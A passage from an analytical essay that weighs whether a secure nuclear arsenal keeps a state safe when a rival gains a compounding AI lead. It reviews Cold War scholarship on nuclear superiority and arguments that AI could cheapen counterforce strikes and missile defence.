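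If they are right, how much a state's wealth matters to its safety depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In the earlier example of compounding growth, the AI leader was 2.3 times as capable as its rival after ten years. If both devote the same share of their resources to the contest between hiding and finding, the rival can keep up as long as countering each dollar the leader spends costs it less than about 43 cents. After twenty years the limit falls to about 21 cents. The rival could spend a larger share of its income, as poor nuclear states do, but it would have to keep raising that share to stay equally safe.

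Lieber and Press also argue that a small, vulnerable arsenal protects its owner in peacetime but endangers it in war. The Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely, but if war had started, American commanders would have had a strong reason to destroy the Soviet weapons at once, which would have done terrible damage to the surrounding country. Lieber and Press apply the same reasoning to China's historically small force.

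The previous section's example helps explain why. In peacetime, the attacker gained from starting a war only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent. Now suppose a war has already begun for another reason, and the stronger side sees a 10 percent chance that its losing enemy will launch its missiles before the war ends. If a launch would mean a loss of 1,000, the stronger side's expected loss is 100. A first strike that cut the chance to 5 percent would reduce the expected loss to 50, so it might look worthwhile, even though a 5 percent risk would have ruled out starting the war. A first strike that left a 50 percent chance of retaliation would raise the expected loss to 500, so it would still be a terrible idea. The danger is therefore greatest for an arsenal that might not survive a first strike, and a state falling behind in AI might end up with one.

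Lieber and Press see a risk of conflict even between two states with secure arsenals. They point to the stability-instability paradox, under which such states could still fight a conventional war or even use a few nuclear weapons. A government that takes this risk seriously will want strong conventional forces, which depend heavily on wealth and technology.

### American policy in the 1970s

The most detailed evidence comes from Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979 that draws heavily on declassified documents. Nuclear revolution theory should have fit this decade well, because it was the high point of détente, a period of reduced tension between the superpowers.

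Green found that American behaviour was far too competitive to fit the theory. Washington sought missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet silos, although a government that accepted mutual vulnerability would have had little use for them. It planned for a long war fought with nuclear and conventional forces together, and wanted command systems that would keep working throughout. If extra weapons were useless, the superpowers should also have found it easy to agree on limits. But in ten years, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced little more than a treaty restricting missile defences and very high ceilings on other weapons.

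American leaders had reasonable grounds for this. Mahnken writes in *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), a discussion of Green's book, that most of them did not consider nuclear deterrence robust. They worried that their own forces and communications might not survive an attack. They were also unsure what Soviet leaders believed, and leaders who thought they could survive a nuclear war would be harder to deter. The Soviet government had built deep shelters for thousands of party officials, and American intelligence judged in a 1975 estimate that Moscow probably expected its civil defences to preserve a political and economic leadership through a nuclear war.

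Green adds two problems that would arise even if everyone had accurate information about the weapons. Under nuclear revolution theory, the side defending the status quo has the advantage in a crisis, because people generally fight harder to keep what they have. But in a dispute such as Berlin in the Cold War or Taiwan today, both sides can sincerely believe they are the defenders. A false belief may also help a government in a crisis, because one that wrongly thinks it is ahead has good reason to hold firm, while one that correctly thinks nobody can win has good reason to back down. Each side therefore has an incentive to find a military advantage, or at least to appear to believe it has one.

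American technical strengths influenced where the United States competed and what it tried to limit. Green argues that officials doubted a democracy could match the Soviet command economy in numbers of missiles, but were confident about quality. American negotiators therefore sought limits on the size of forces while protecting work on cruise missiles and on missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Green judges that these efforts, along with better tracking of Soviet submarines, brought the United States close to escaping mutual vulnerability, though it never did. Green thinks they still brought peacetime benefits, such as reassuring allies and diverting Soviet money into contests where it bought less.

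Jasen Castillo, who was persuaded by most of Green's book, points out in Mahnken's roundtable that Cold War studies of even limited nuclear attacks put casualties in the tens of millions on each side. An American government that had broken the Soviet ability to destroy the country might still have faced the loss of several cities, and Castillo doubts that this advantage would have made it much bolder. Green answers that nobody can know in advance how much superiority is enough to be useful in bargaining, and he fears that governments may one day find out by trying.

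### Necessity, politics or error

Jervis attributed this kind of behaviour mostly to error. Many supporters of nuclear revolution theory also blamed domestic politics, in which generals wanted bigger forces, arms companies wanted contracts, and hawkish politicians supported both.

In Mahnken's roundtable, Scott Sagan supports the second explanation with evidence that presidents had been making policy for a war their own forces were not prepared to fight. In 1974 the White House ordered planners to prepare options that would spare major Soviet cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s officials discovered that the military planners had defined "city" so that an attack under those options would have obliterated every major Soviet city.

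Green replies that this example supports the critics. The civilians wanted flexible plans for fighting a nuclear war, and the military slowed them down because it preferred its plan for a single enormous attack. Green also looked for signs that the defence industry had shaped the preferences of presidents and Congress and found few. This is a good answer to the claim that soldiers and contractors forced an arms race on reluctant leaders, but the leaders themselves could still have been wrong.

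Sagan objects more fundamentally that Waltz and Jervis were advising governments, not predicting what they would do, so a government that ignored them doesn't refute them. Green responds that such advice implies sensible leaders have no good reason to reject it, and claims to have found several good reasons. Both points seem right, but neither settles the decoupling claim. The United States bought many counterforce weapons in the 1970s, which is evidence that its leaders felt insecure but hardly evidence that anyone would have conquered the country if they had bought fewer.

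Much of the insecurity was about defending other countries. An American president had to persuade West Germans that the United States would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg, and the promise sounded more believable if American forces were superior. Castillo suspects that without such promises the arms race would still have happened, but much less intensely. Green agrees that alliances mattered and argues that they still drive American policy, which depends on defending places close to rivals who care about them more than the United States does. On this account, relative power kept most of its value for protecting allies and other interests, but less of it for protecting the homeland.

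D'Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, defends the theory with the counterexample of China, which for decades kept a small arsenal, promised not to use nuclear weapons first and did without short-range battlefield weapons. China fell far behind both superpowers in numbers, and no disaster followed. D'Ambruoso adds that the United States accepted strict limits on missile defences for thirty years, so its later interest in them was also a choice.

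China has since built new silo fields, which suggests that its leaders no longer trust a small arsenal. D'Ambruoso anticipates this objection and says that China did not have to expand. That may be right, but a government deciding whether to rely on a small arsenal has to consider what its rival may be able to do in twenty years, and Beijing had long watched American sensors, conventional missiles and missile defences improve. Probably China's restraint was safe while it lasted but became less reassuring as the technical gap grew.

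D'Ambruoso also argues that crises between nuclear powers stay under control because everyone involved fears losing control. As the Cuban missile crisis grew more dangerous, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tightened his control over the weapons. Avey similarly finds that the critics' own books support the idea that fear of unintended escalation restrains leaders. The pressure to compete also varies with a state's technology, conventional forces and commitments abroad, so a cautious state with few distant allies may feel little of it.

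Nuclear-armed states have shown restraint toward each other, but the record is short. Green counts only two conventional wars between them and a handful of nuclear crises up to the time of writing, and notes that trade and the small number of great powers, among other things, may also help explain the peace. With so few crises, it is hard to tell whether deterrence is reliable or fails one time in thirty.

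### Does the larger arsenal win?

If superiority helps a state win crises, an AI leader could benefit from an advantage far too small to allow a disarming first strike. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) proposes that leaders in a nuclear crisis compete by running risks, as in Fearon's auction, and that the side expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war can tolerate a higher chance of one. That side could then push harder and would be more likely to get its way.

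In the earlier version of the auction, the AI leader stood to gain 50 and lose 1,000, so it would accept a risk of up to 5 percent. If superiority reduced its expected loss to 400, it would accept up to 12.5 percent and outbid a rival that also had 50 at stake but still expected to lose 1,000. A rival that valued the issue at 500 would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, and the leader could outbid it only if superiority reduced the leader's own expected loss below 100. So even if Kroenig is right about the mechanism, superiority should decide contests in which the two sides have similar stakes, and matter much less when one side is defending its existence.

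To test the theory, Kroenig collected 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. They involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side, giving 52 "dyads". After allowing for conventional strength and other factors, he found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his 2018 book, reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

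Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. They studied compellence, the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing or give something up. They expect such threats to work when the challenger can credibly seize what it wants, or can carry out the threat with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, since they tend to ruin whatever they are used on and using them would do enormous harm to the user's own interests. Across more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

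| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A crisis between two nuclear-armed states | A military threat demanding that a state change its behaviour |
| Sample | 52 dyads (26 pairs) from 20 crises | More than 200 threats, 1918–2001 |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to the demand |
| Main finding | The larger arsenal is associated with winning | Nuclear weapons bring no advantage |

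Kroenig and Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they define success differently. A state that keeps what it already has can count as a winner in Kroenig's data, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask only whether a state gained something new. They returned to the question in "Standoffs", a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). According to Avey's summary, the book finds that nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help states deter but not compel, largely because defenders care more about what is at stake. A larger arsenal could therefore help a state resist demands without helping it impose its own.

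Many of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample involve at least one state without nuclear weapons, and some predate the bomb, so most of them provide little evidence about two states that can destroy each other. Kroenig's cases are closer to the question, but there are very few of them, and pairs drawn from the same crisis are not independent. Recoding a few outcomes could change the result considerably. Kroenig also measures superiority by arsenal size, whereas an AI lead would probably improve the accuracy of weapons and the information that guides their use long before it affected their number.

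Both studies face the problem that states choose which crises to enter. Suppose a superior state has 100 disputes with a weaker one. In 60 of them, the weaker state expects trouble and gives in quietly. The other 40 become open confrontations because the weaker state cares unusually strongly about them, and the superior state gets its way in only 8. A researcher who counts only the open confrontations finds a success rate of 20 percent and concludes that superiority is nearly useless, although the superior state got what it wanted in 68 of the 100 disputes. Conversely, if the superior state picks fights only over things that matter much more to it than to its rival, it will win often, and the researcher may attribute to its missiles wins that came from its greater interest in the outcome.

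Kroenig and his opponents both tried to adjust their statistics for selection effects. But Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies handle selection badly, so both camps have drawn conclusions that the evidence can't support. This criticism is fair because states that give in quietly leave few records.

Some scholars would rather study a few important crises closely. A Stimson Center commentary on Kroenig's book argues that the debate depends on a handful of cases in which leaders took serious risks, and that the crises over Congo and Angola are not among them. The center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines four crises that advocates of superiority often cite: Cuba in 1962, the Soviet border conflict with China in 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Using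 declassified documents and transcripts, it rejects the view that these crises prove the value of a nuclear advantage.

Researchers can interpret the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for nuclear superiority, a victory for local conventional superiority, or a trade. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union took its missiles home. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean, promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that different crises follow different logics, in which case the average effect of nuclear superiority across all crises would not be very informative.

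The evidence so far is at best modestly encouraging for an AI leader. Superiority may help slightly, especially in keeping what a state already has, but nobody has shown that it lets a state take something vital from a rival that can retaliate.

### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, many of them on submarines. This is evidence against the claim that a secure arsenal guarantees a state's survival.

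The Soviet Union broke up without foreign military intervention, and its nuclear missiles were useless against voters, nationalists and officials who had stopped obeying Moscow. Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989 after Moscow declined to save them by force. Several Soviet republics then pressed for independence, a coup by hardliners failed in August 1991, and by the end of the year the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had agreed to dissolve the union.

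Economic lag probably contributed a good deal to this. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whom Green quotes, explain the change in Soviet foreign policy partly by the country's economic decline and by the globalisation of production, from which Soviet industry was largely cut off. Military competition worsened the decline because the Soviet Union was trying to match a much richer group of countries, and the engineers and materials that went into missiles could not go into anything else. It is hard to say how much worse, because Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs and estimates of the military burden therefore vary widely.

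Brooks and Wohlforth add that nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept. Kenneth Oye, also quoted by Green, goes further, arguing that a relatively peaceful nuclear environment encouraged liberalisation and decentralisation inside the Soviet bloc. If so, the arsenal may have contributed to the Soviet collapse by making leaders feel safe from invasion. Leaders who feared invasion might have kept tighter control over Eastern Europe and their own republics.

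But economic lag alone can't explain the Soviet break-up. The Soviet economy had been losing ground for years before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, and North Korea has survived a far greater gap. Gorbachev's decision to loosen political control, and the nationalism that followed, came between the economic trouble and the end of the state. Economic lag and the arms race seem to have played a large part in the decision to retreat and reform, and a smaller, less direct part in the dissolution.

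Despite its nuclear deterrent, the Soviet Union first lost its allies and influence. It then lost interests that any government would call vital, including much of its territory and its own hold on power, though mainly to people inside its borders. It remained protected from conquest until its last day, and Russia inherited that protection with the arsenal. The decoupling claim holds if "survival" means safety from attack, but not if it means the continued existence of the state and its government.

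The same case is also somewhat reassuring. The Soviet Union was a declining superpower with the usual reasons to fear the future, yet it gave up its empire without starting a major war. This is consistent with Fearon's argument that a state with a secure deterrent has little reason to fight before its position gets worse. But it is only one case, and a different Soviet leader might have chosen differently.

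For Chinese leaders watching an American AI lead grow, the Soviet example would be more relevant than the prospect of an invasion. Slow growth beside a booming rival could discredit the ruling party, and more nuclear-armed submarines would not prevent that. But a government can respond to falling behind in many ways, and China is far more closely tied into world production than the Soviet Union ever was.

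### An AI race on the critics' terms

If the critics are right, governments will not treat an AI race calmly just because their arsenals are secure. American leaders in the 1970s had thousands of warheads and still feared what the Soviets might achieve with a few more years of work. A compounding AI lead would give the trailing state much better reason for that fear, and the leading state would be more tempted to test how far its advantage could go.

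The advantage from AI might build gradually. Green stresses in Mahnken's roundtable that the most important American gains late in the Cold War came from steady improvements in missile accuracy and submarine quieting, and that new fuses have more recently made an existing warhead much more effective against fixed targets. AI could alter the balance in a similar way, by making sensors a little better and repairs and targeting a little faster each year, without any single invention that a rival could notice and counter.

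An AI lead would also be difficult to see. Green prefers competition in real technology to competition in impressions, because both sides can observe a real advantage and adjust to it. Software that analyses sonar recordings is much harder to observe than a silo field. A follower might think the software works far better than it does, and so might a leader that trusts its contractors' claims. Green argues that crises can reward the side with false confidence, so an AI lead could be dangerous even if it did nothing to threaten submarines at sea.

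Arms control would probably also become harder. In SALT, the United States tried to limit what the Soviet Union did best and keep its own strengths out of the agreement. A country leading in AI would have a similar interest in capping warheads but not its own software. A rival that relied on more warheads to make up for worse technology would have little reason to accept, and Green describes China as strongly opposed to any agreement that would keep its arsenal modest.

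## The case that a large AI lead can defeat a nuclear deterrent

Lieber, Press and Green expect better technology to wear down a rival's second-strike capability gradually. Several writers on advanced AI expect this to happen much faster. They argue that a state with a large enough AI lead could destroy or neutralise a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could replace them. If they are right, the decoupling claim would fail when a lagging state most needed it to hold.

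Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its owner a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably let a state destroy a rival's arsenal without suffering significant casualties. If AI improved very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

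*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines a "strategic monopoly" as the position of a state that alone has superintelligence and that no rival can resist. It distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overpowers its rivals by means short of nuclear war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the paper's premise as a forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if one rival alone built superintelligence. Nuclear revolution theory implies that a state with a secure arsenal would have no reason for that fear.

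### Decades of weapons research in a few years

Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, which makes it more worrying than any single new weapon. If AI research ran ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into one year. A state one year behind would then face systems it had not expected for another decade.

Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to weapons, imagining billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and soon after to stealth and precision weapons.

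Aschenbrenner's main evidence for what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He stresses that the coalition's advantages were fairly ordinary, such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and concludes that a decisive lead doesn't depend on "godlike advances".

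But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The war is good evidence that better technology wins conventional battles, which Fearon also accepts. It doesn't show whether the coalition would have attacked if Saddam Hussein could still have destroyed several American cities after losing his tanks. The coalition had also spent years buying its weapons and training people to use them, so its better technology was already in the field and not only in laboratories.

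*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a better historical comparison. Long-range missiles, thermonuclear bombs and missiles with several warheads all threatened deterrence when they were new, but each arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. The essay argues that such a weapon might have ended deterrence if it had arrived all at once. If the United States had acquired a finished force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could spread its weapons across more kinds of launcher.

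The danger arises when a rival can develop a way to threaten a deterrent faster than the state that owns it can develop a countermeasure. Suppose a lagging state needs six years to build quieter submarines or find somewhere else to hide its missiles, and it starts as soon as its rival begins work on a new way to find its current submarines. If the rival needs ten years, the lagging state finishes four years early. If AI cuts the rival's ten years to two, the lagging state is exposed for four years, even though it responded immediately.

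### Cheaper weapons

Faster research wouldn't be enough if the resulting weapons cost too much to build in large numbers. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that nothing in physics rules out a disarming first strike. He argues that deterrence has been protected because doing everything such a strike requires on a large enough scale is so expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

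He explains the consequences through the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose a missile costs the lagging state $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs the AI leader $10 million. If the lagging state adds 100 missiles for $100 million, the leader has to spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the price of a missile stays the same, the leader can stop those 100 missiles for $10 million. The lagging state would then have to outspend a richer rival ten to one to maintain its deterrent.

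These figures are illustrative, but the drop from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, which is more than Pimpale's own forecast provides. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and if the leader needed several interceptors for each missile, it would still have to spend more than the lagging state. Pimpale also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same, but a state with somewhat older AI would probably save money too. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the lagging state's fell fivefold, an interceptor would cost $1 million, five times as much as a $200,000 missile.

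Pimpale argues that costs could fall far because aerospace companies mostly pay for thinking. He cites a 2021 article in which the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors gave aerospace manufacturing an AI exposure score of 0.519, in the 70th percentile of all industries and about the same as real estate. The score compares industries with one another, so it doesn't mean that AI could do 52 percent of the work. Pimpale's more useful evidence comes from the financial filings of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

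| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Assembly and launch work, factory engineering, materials and parts |

If AI did all the work in the first two rows for free, and the propellant and test sites were also free, only the third row, the cost of revenues, would remain. Total costs would fall by about half at one company and by about two-thirds at the other. To get a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the cost of revenues by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of that money pays engineers whose work AI could do, but much of it pays for welders, metal and electronics. On these figures, a tenfold reduction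 looks hard to reach without progress in robotics, though Pimpale says his forecast doesn't require it.

He answers part of this well by arguing that the bought-in parts are themselves expensive because of the thinking that went into them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. The difference is mainly the cost of research and testing, which the maker must recover from a few sales. Military versions cost even more because of the paperwork and because engineers with security clearances are scarce and well paid.

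Large orders would also reduce the star tracker's price, even without AI. If a government ordered 50,000 of them, research and testing would add little to the price of each one. A disarming first strike would involve very large orders, so part of the saving that Pimpale expects from AI would come from buying in volume, which any rich state can do.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale forecasts that the cost of an American interceptor for long-range missiles could fall from about $70 million to $3 million. He suspects that a company such as SpaceX could already make one for perhaps a quarter of the current price without AI, so AI would account for roughly the last sixfold reduction. Each interceptor also sits in a silo costing about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI-assisted research to make digging and pouring concrete much cheaper. The cost of an interceptor with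 its own silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries. If ten shared the cost of one silo, each would come to about $5 million.

His evidence makes a severalfold reduction plausible but doesn't establish the hundredfold reduction in his example. A smaller reduction could still matter for weapons and sensors where the two sides' costs are already close.

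### Partial measures that add up

An attacker might avoid most of the retaliation without finding every missile, stopping every launch order or intercepting every warhead. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage would come from being able to do three things together, which are delaying a launch on warning, destroying most of the forces designed to survive an attack, and intercepting what remains. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* finds that an attack on nuclear forces alone is unlikely to succeed and lists serious problems with missile defence alone, but considers it plausible that the two together could succeed.

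If the lagging state again has 200 launchers, each with one missile, an attack that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 20. If disrupted communications keep half of those from firing in time, ten missiles are launched, and if interceptors stop 90 percent of them, one gets through on average. Any one of these measures alone would have let at least 20 missiles through.

In the earlier war example, an attacker gained only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent. To meet that threshold, a single measure would have to succeed against 99.995 percent of the launchers. Three independent measures would each need to succeed a little over 96 percent of the time, which is still very hard but seems much more achievable for engineers. Each measure can also help the others. For example, attacking command and control for even a few hours would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining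 launchers.

The weakness is the assumption that failures are independent. A single missed submarine can carry 10 to 20 missiles, so failures would come in clusters. A warning would also make every measure harder at once, because the target's submarines would leave port, its trucks would scatter and its officers would prepare to launch. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, since most of the target's weapons would be in known places.

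But surprise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Pimpale expects effective missile defences to take three to five years to build and says that nobody could disguise them. A rival that saw thousands of interceptors being built would have years to build more warheads and would probably stop leaving its missile trucks in their garages. The attacker would want to keep its new sensors secret for as long as possible, but the rival could infer from the missile defences what such sensors might be for. Pimpale answers that the leader could also prepare openly and count on its rival giving in without a war, provided that the leader's faster research stayed ahead of the rival's countermeasures.

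All three measures would also have to become practical at about the same time. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all three would be one in eight. That is probably too low, because the same AI would help with all three, but the chance of getting them all can't exceed the chance of getting the hardest one.

If one missile would get through on average, and each launcher's chance of getting a missile through is independent of the others, the attacker still faces about a 63 percent chance that at least one arrives. Rodriguez, introducing the interview with Lalwani and Winter-Levy for 80,000 Hours, calls even a first strike that is 95 percent effective a massive gamble. Leaders who would accept losing a city need a smaller AI lead than leaders who would not, and Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may accept greater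 losses. He also thinks that more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, killing tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of millions, which would make the attack easier to order.

### Deterrents that only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mainly argues that a nuclear deterrent gives a state that lags in AI more time to respond. It does not conclude that an AI leader would soon be able to disarm everyone. While a first strike looks too risky, the leader waits, and the lagging state can use the delay to build new submarines, decoys or other weapons. These keep a first strike risky for some years longer, which gives the state time to build more. This can continue until the rapid pace of invention slows, but only if the lagging state can renew its forces as fast as the leader makes them obsolete. According to the essay, that requires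 a comparable AI industry.

Suppose the leader finds a way around each new hiding method after four years. A state that needs three years to develop a replacement can stay safe indefinitely if it keeps spending. If AI shortens the leader's cycle to two years, the same state is exposed for one year in every three, and it can close this gap only by developing replacements faster. A large initial arsenal would delay the problem by a few years but not solve it.

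Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about defences against powerful AI in general. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that such defences will be possible only with comparably powerful AI, and he worries that a compounding lead could become very hard to catch.

According to the essay, whether an AI lead can defeat a deterrent therefore depends on the state. The United States could probably not undermine China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to renew its forces. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. Russia has a huge and varied arsenal, but according to the essay it has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its arsenal would eventually become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, which makes them easier to disarm and pressure.

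The essay's verdict on Russia goes beyond its evidence. The verdict relies on Russia's economy withering until the country is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. That could happen, but it would not show that anyone had defeated Russia's nuclear deterrent, just as the Soviet collapse did not show that anyone had defeated the Soviet one.

The obvious response for a state without good AI is to build more of the same weapons. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, since states understand missiles and warheads well and can mass-produce them without advanced AI, but he doubts it would work for long. Earlier arms races tended to end when both sides found them too expensive. In this one, the leader's costs would keep falling, giving it less and less reason to stop.

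A lagging state may not need a comparable AI industry, though, because many of Fearon's countermeasures require no advanced AI. It could also steal AI technology that it can't develop itself. Aschenbrenner himself considered security at American AI companies so poor in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms, and perhaps the finished models. If he was right, a lead of a couple of years would be hard to keep for that long.

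### Factories, tests and armies

The forecasts extend several trends, some much better supported than others. Pimpale assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace until the mid-2030s, and expects it to finish multi-day software tasks by itself in the early 2030s. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this part of the forecast may be too cautious.

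He then assumes that electrical and mechanical engineering will follow software, because AI has improved at similar rates in different fields. This is less certain, and he concedes that current models often make mistakes about physical objects. He blames a shortage of training data that companies could pay to fix. There is no trend line for the last and longest step, which is turning good designs into thousands of working weapons.

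In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That record suggests some caution here, because a plan to disarm a nuclear power would need legislatures, allies and armed services to cooperate for years, as well as computing and energy.

Pimpale acknowledges the main technical limit, a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. Under this rule, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If a weapon takes five years to design and another five to build, test and introduce, designing it ten times faster reduces the total from ten years to five and a half. Even instant design would leave five years. To fit a century of military progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, factories and test ranges would also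 have to become ten times faster.

Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build both the weapons and more robot factories. He expects this to let the leader produce billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This would remove much of the delay, but it requires a revolution in robotics as well as in AI, and the robot factories would have to be built first. Pimpale's slower timetable is more plausible. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a usable first-strike capability. Even then, he warns, mass production depends on know-how that workers gain in factories and that AI may not be able to supply. The rate of rocket launches would also limit the deployment of anything that has to go into orbit.

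Some improvements would avoid most of these delays. The United States already plans to begin launching a constellation of radar satellites in 2028, and better software could make deployed satellites and sensors more useful within weeks. Such improvements seem the most realistic way for an AI lead to surprise a rival.

Testing is harder to speed up. An attacker can't rehearse the whole operation, so it might use AI to simulate it. Kreps and colleagues include Fearon's objection that such models depend on many assumptions, and that without real data it would be very hard to know whether an AI's forecasts were better than older ones or badly misleading. A president told that the attack had a 99 percent chance of success would have no record of similar attacks to check that figure against.

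### Arguments from unlimited capability

Fearon complains more broadly that many claims about superintelligence have no rules. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone imagines that AGI produces a perfect missile defence, Fearon replies that nuclear states could smuggle bombs into the defended country, as criminals smuggle drugs. The other person can then imagine that AGI detects all smuggling. No fact about submarines or missiles can count against the claim, because its defender can always imagine an AI that overcomes the obstacle.

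He adds that anyone who really believed AI could do anything the laws of physics allow would conclude that the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build such AI would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race and whose list of possibilities includes remotely switching off all of an enemy's nuclear weapons.

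The charge of making up the rules largely does not apply to Pimpale's argument, which relies on satellites, interceptors and guidance systems that engineers already understand. He asks whether AI could make enough of them cheaply enough and soon enough. Other people can check his prices, timetable and physics, any of which could be wrong. Fearon's doubts about complexity and testing still apply.

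A second reply concerns the unnamed inventions. Hendrycks and colleagues point to "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody can list in advance. A strategist in 1900 who considered only weapons engineers could already describe would have left out the atomic bomb, which mattered more than everything on the list. If superintelligence produced several inventions of that importance in a few years, a careful review of known technology could miss the one that mattered. This is probably the best reply available to defenders of this position, and Fearon's examples of what AI can't do, such as predicting a coin toss, don't really answer it.

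The argument that a large AI lead could produce unforeseen inventions gives a government no way to predict what they will be or which side they will help. They might make missiles impossible to hide, or they might give a weak state a cheap new way to retaliate. Proponents of the argument assume that the leader would benefit more because it would do most of the inventing. That is reasonable for inventions in general but less so here, because the leader has to stop nearly every weapon and the lagging state needs only a few to work.

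Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI. He admits that the methods he worries about may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, while warning that nobody knows which defences would work. Even a 5 percent chance of losing a deterrent would justify a good deal of spending to protect it. Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim, that a state with a two-year AI lead would probably succeed in disarming its rival. To support it, he would need to show that particular methods of finding, disabling and intercepting nuclear weapons are likely to work.

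## The case that an AI lead can coerce rivals without provoking nuclear retaliation

Even if nobody learns to track submarines or stop a large missile attack, a country that leads in AI might still get much of what it wants from a nuclear-armed rival. It could help its allies win wars against the rival's allies, cut the rival off from the best technology, sabotage its industry without leaving proof of who did it, or turn its citizens against their government. It would only have to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation. People who make this argument can accept that a secure arsenal prevents conquest, but doubt that it prevents much else.

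A nuclear threat is hard to believe when little is at stake, because carrying it out would hurt the state making it far more than giving in would. In the earlier auction, where each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a state could accept up to a 50 percent risk of war to keep something worth 500. To keep something worth 5, it should accept no more than a 0.5 percent risk, which may be too small to frighten anyone.

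### Safe at home, weaker abroad

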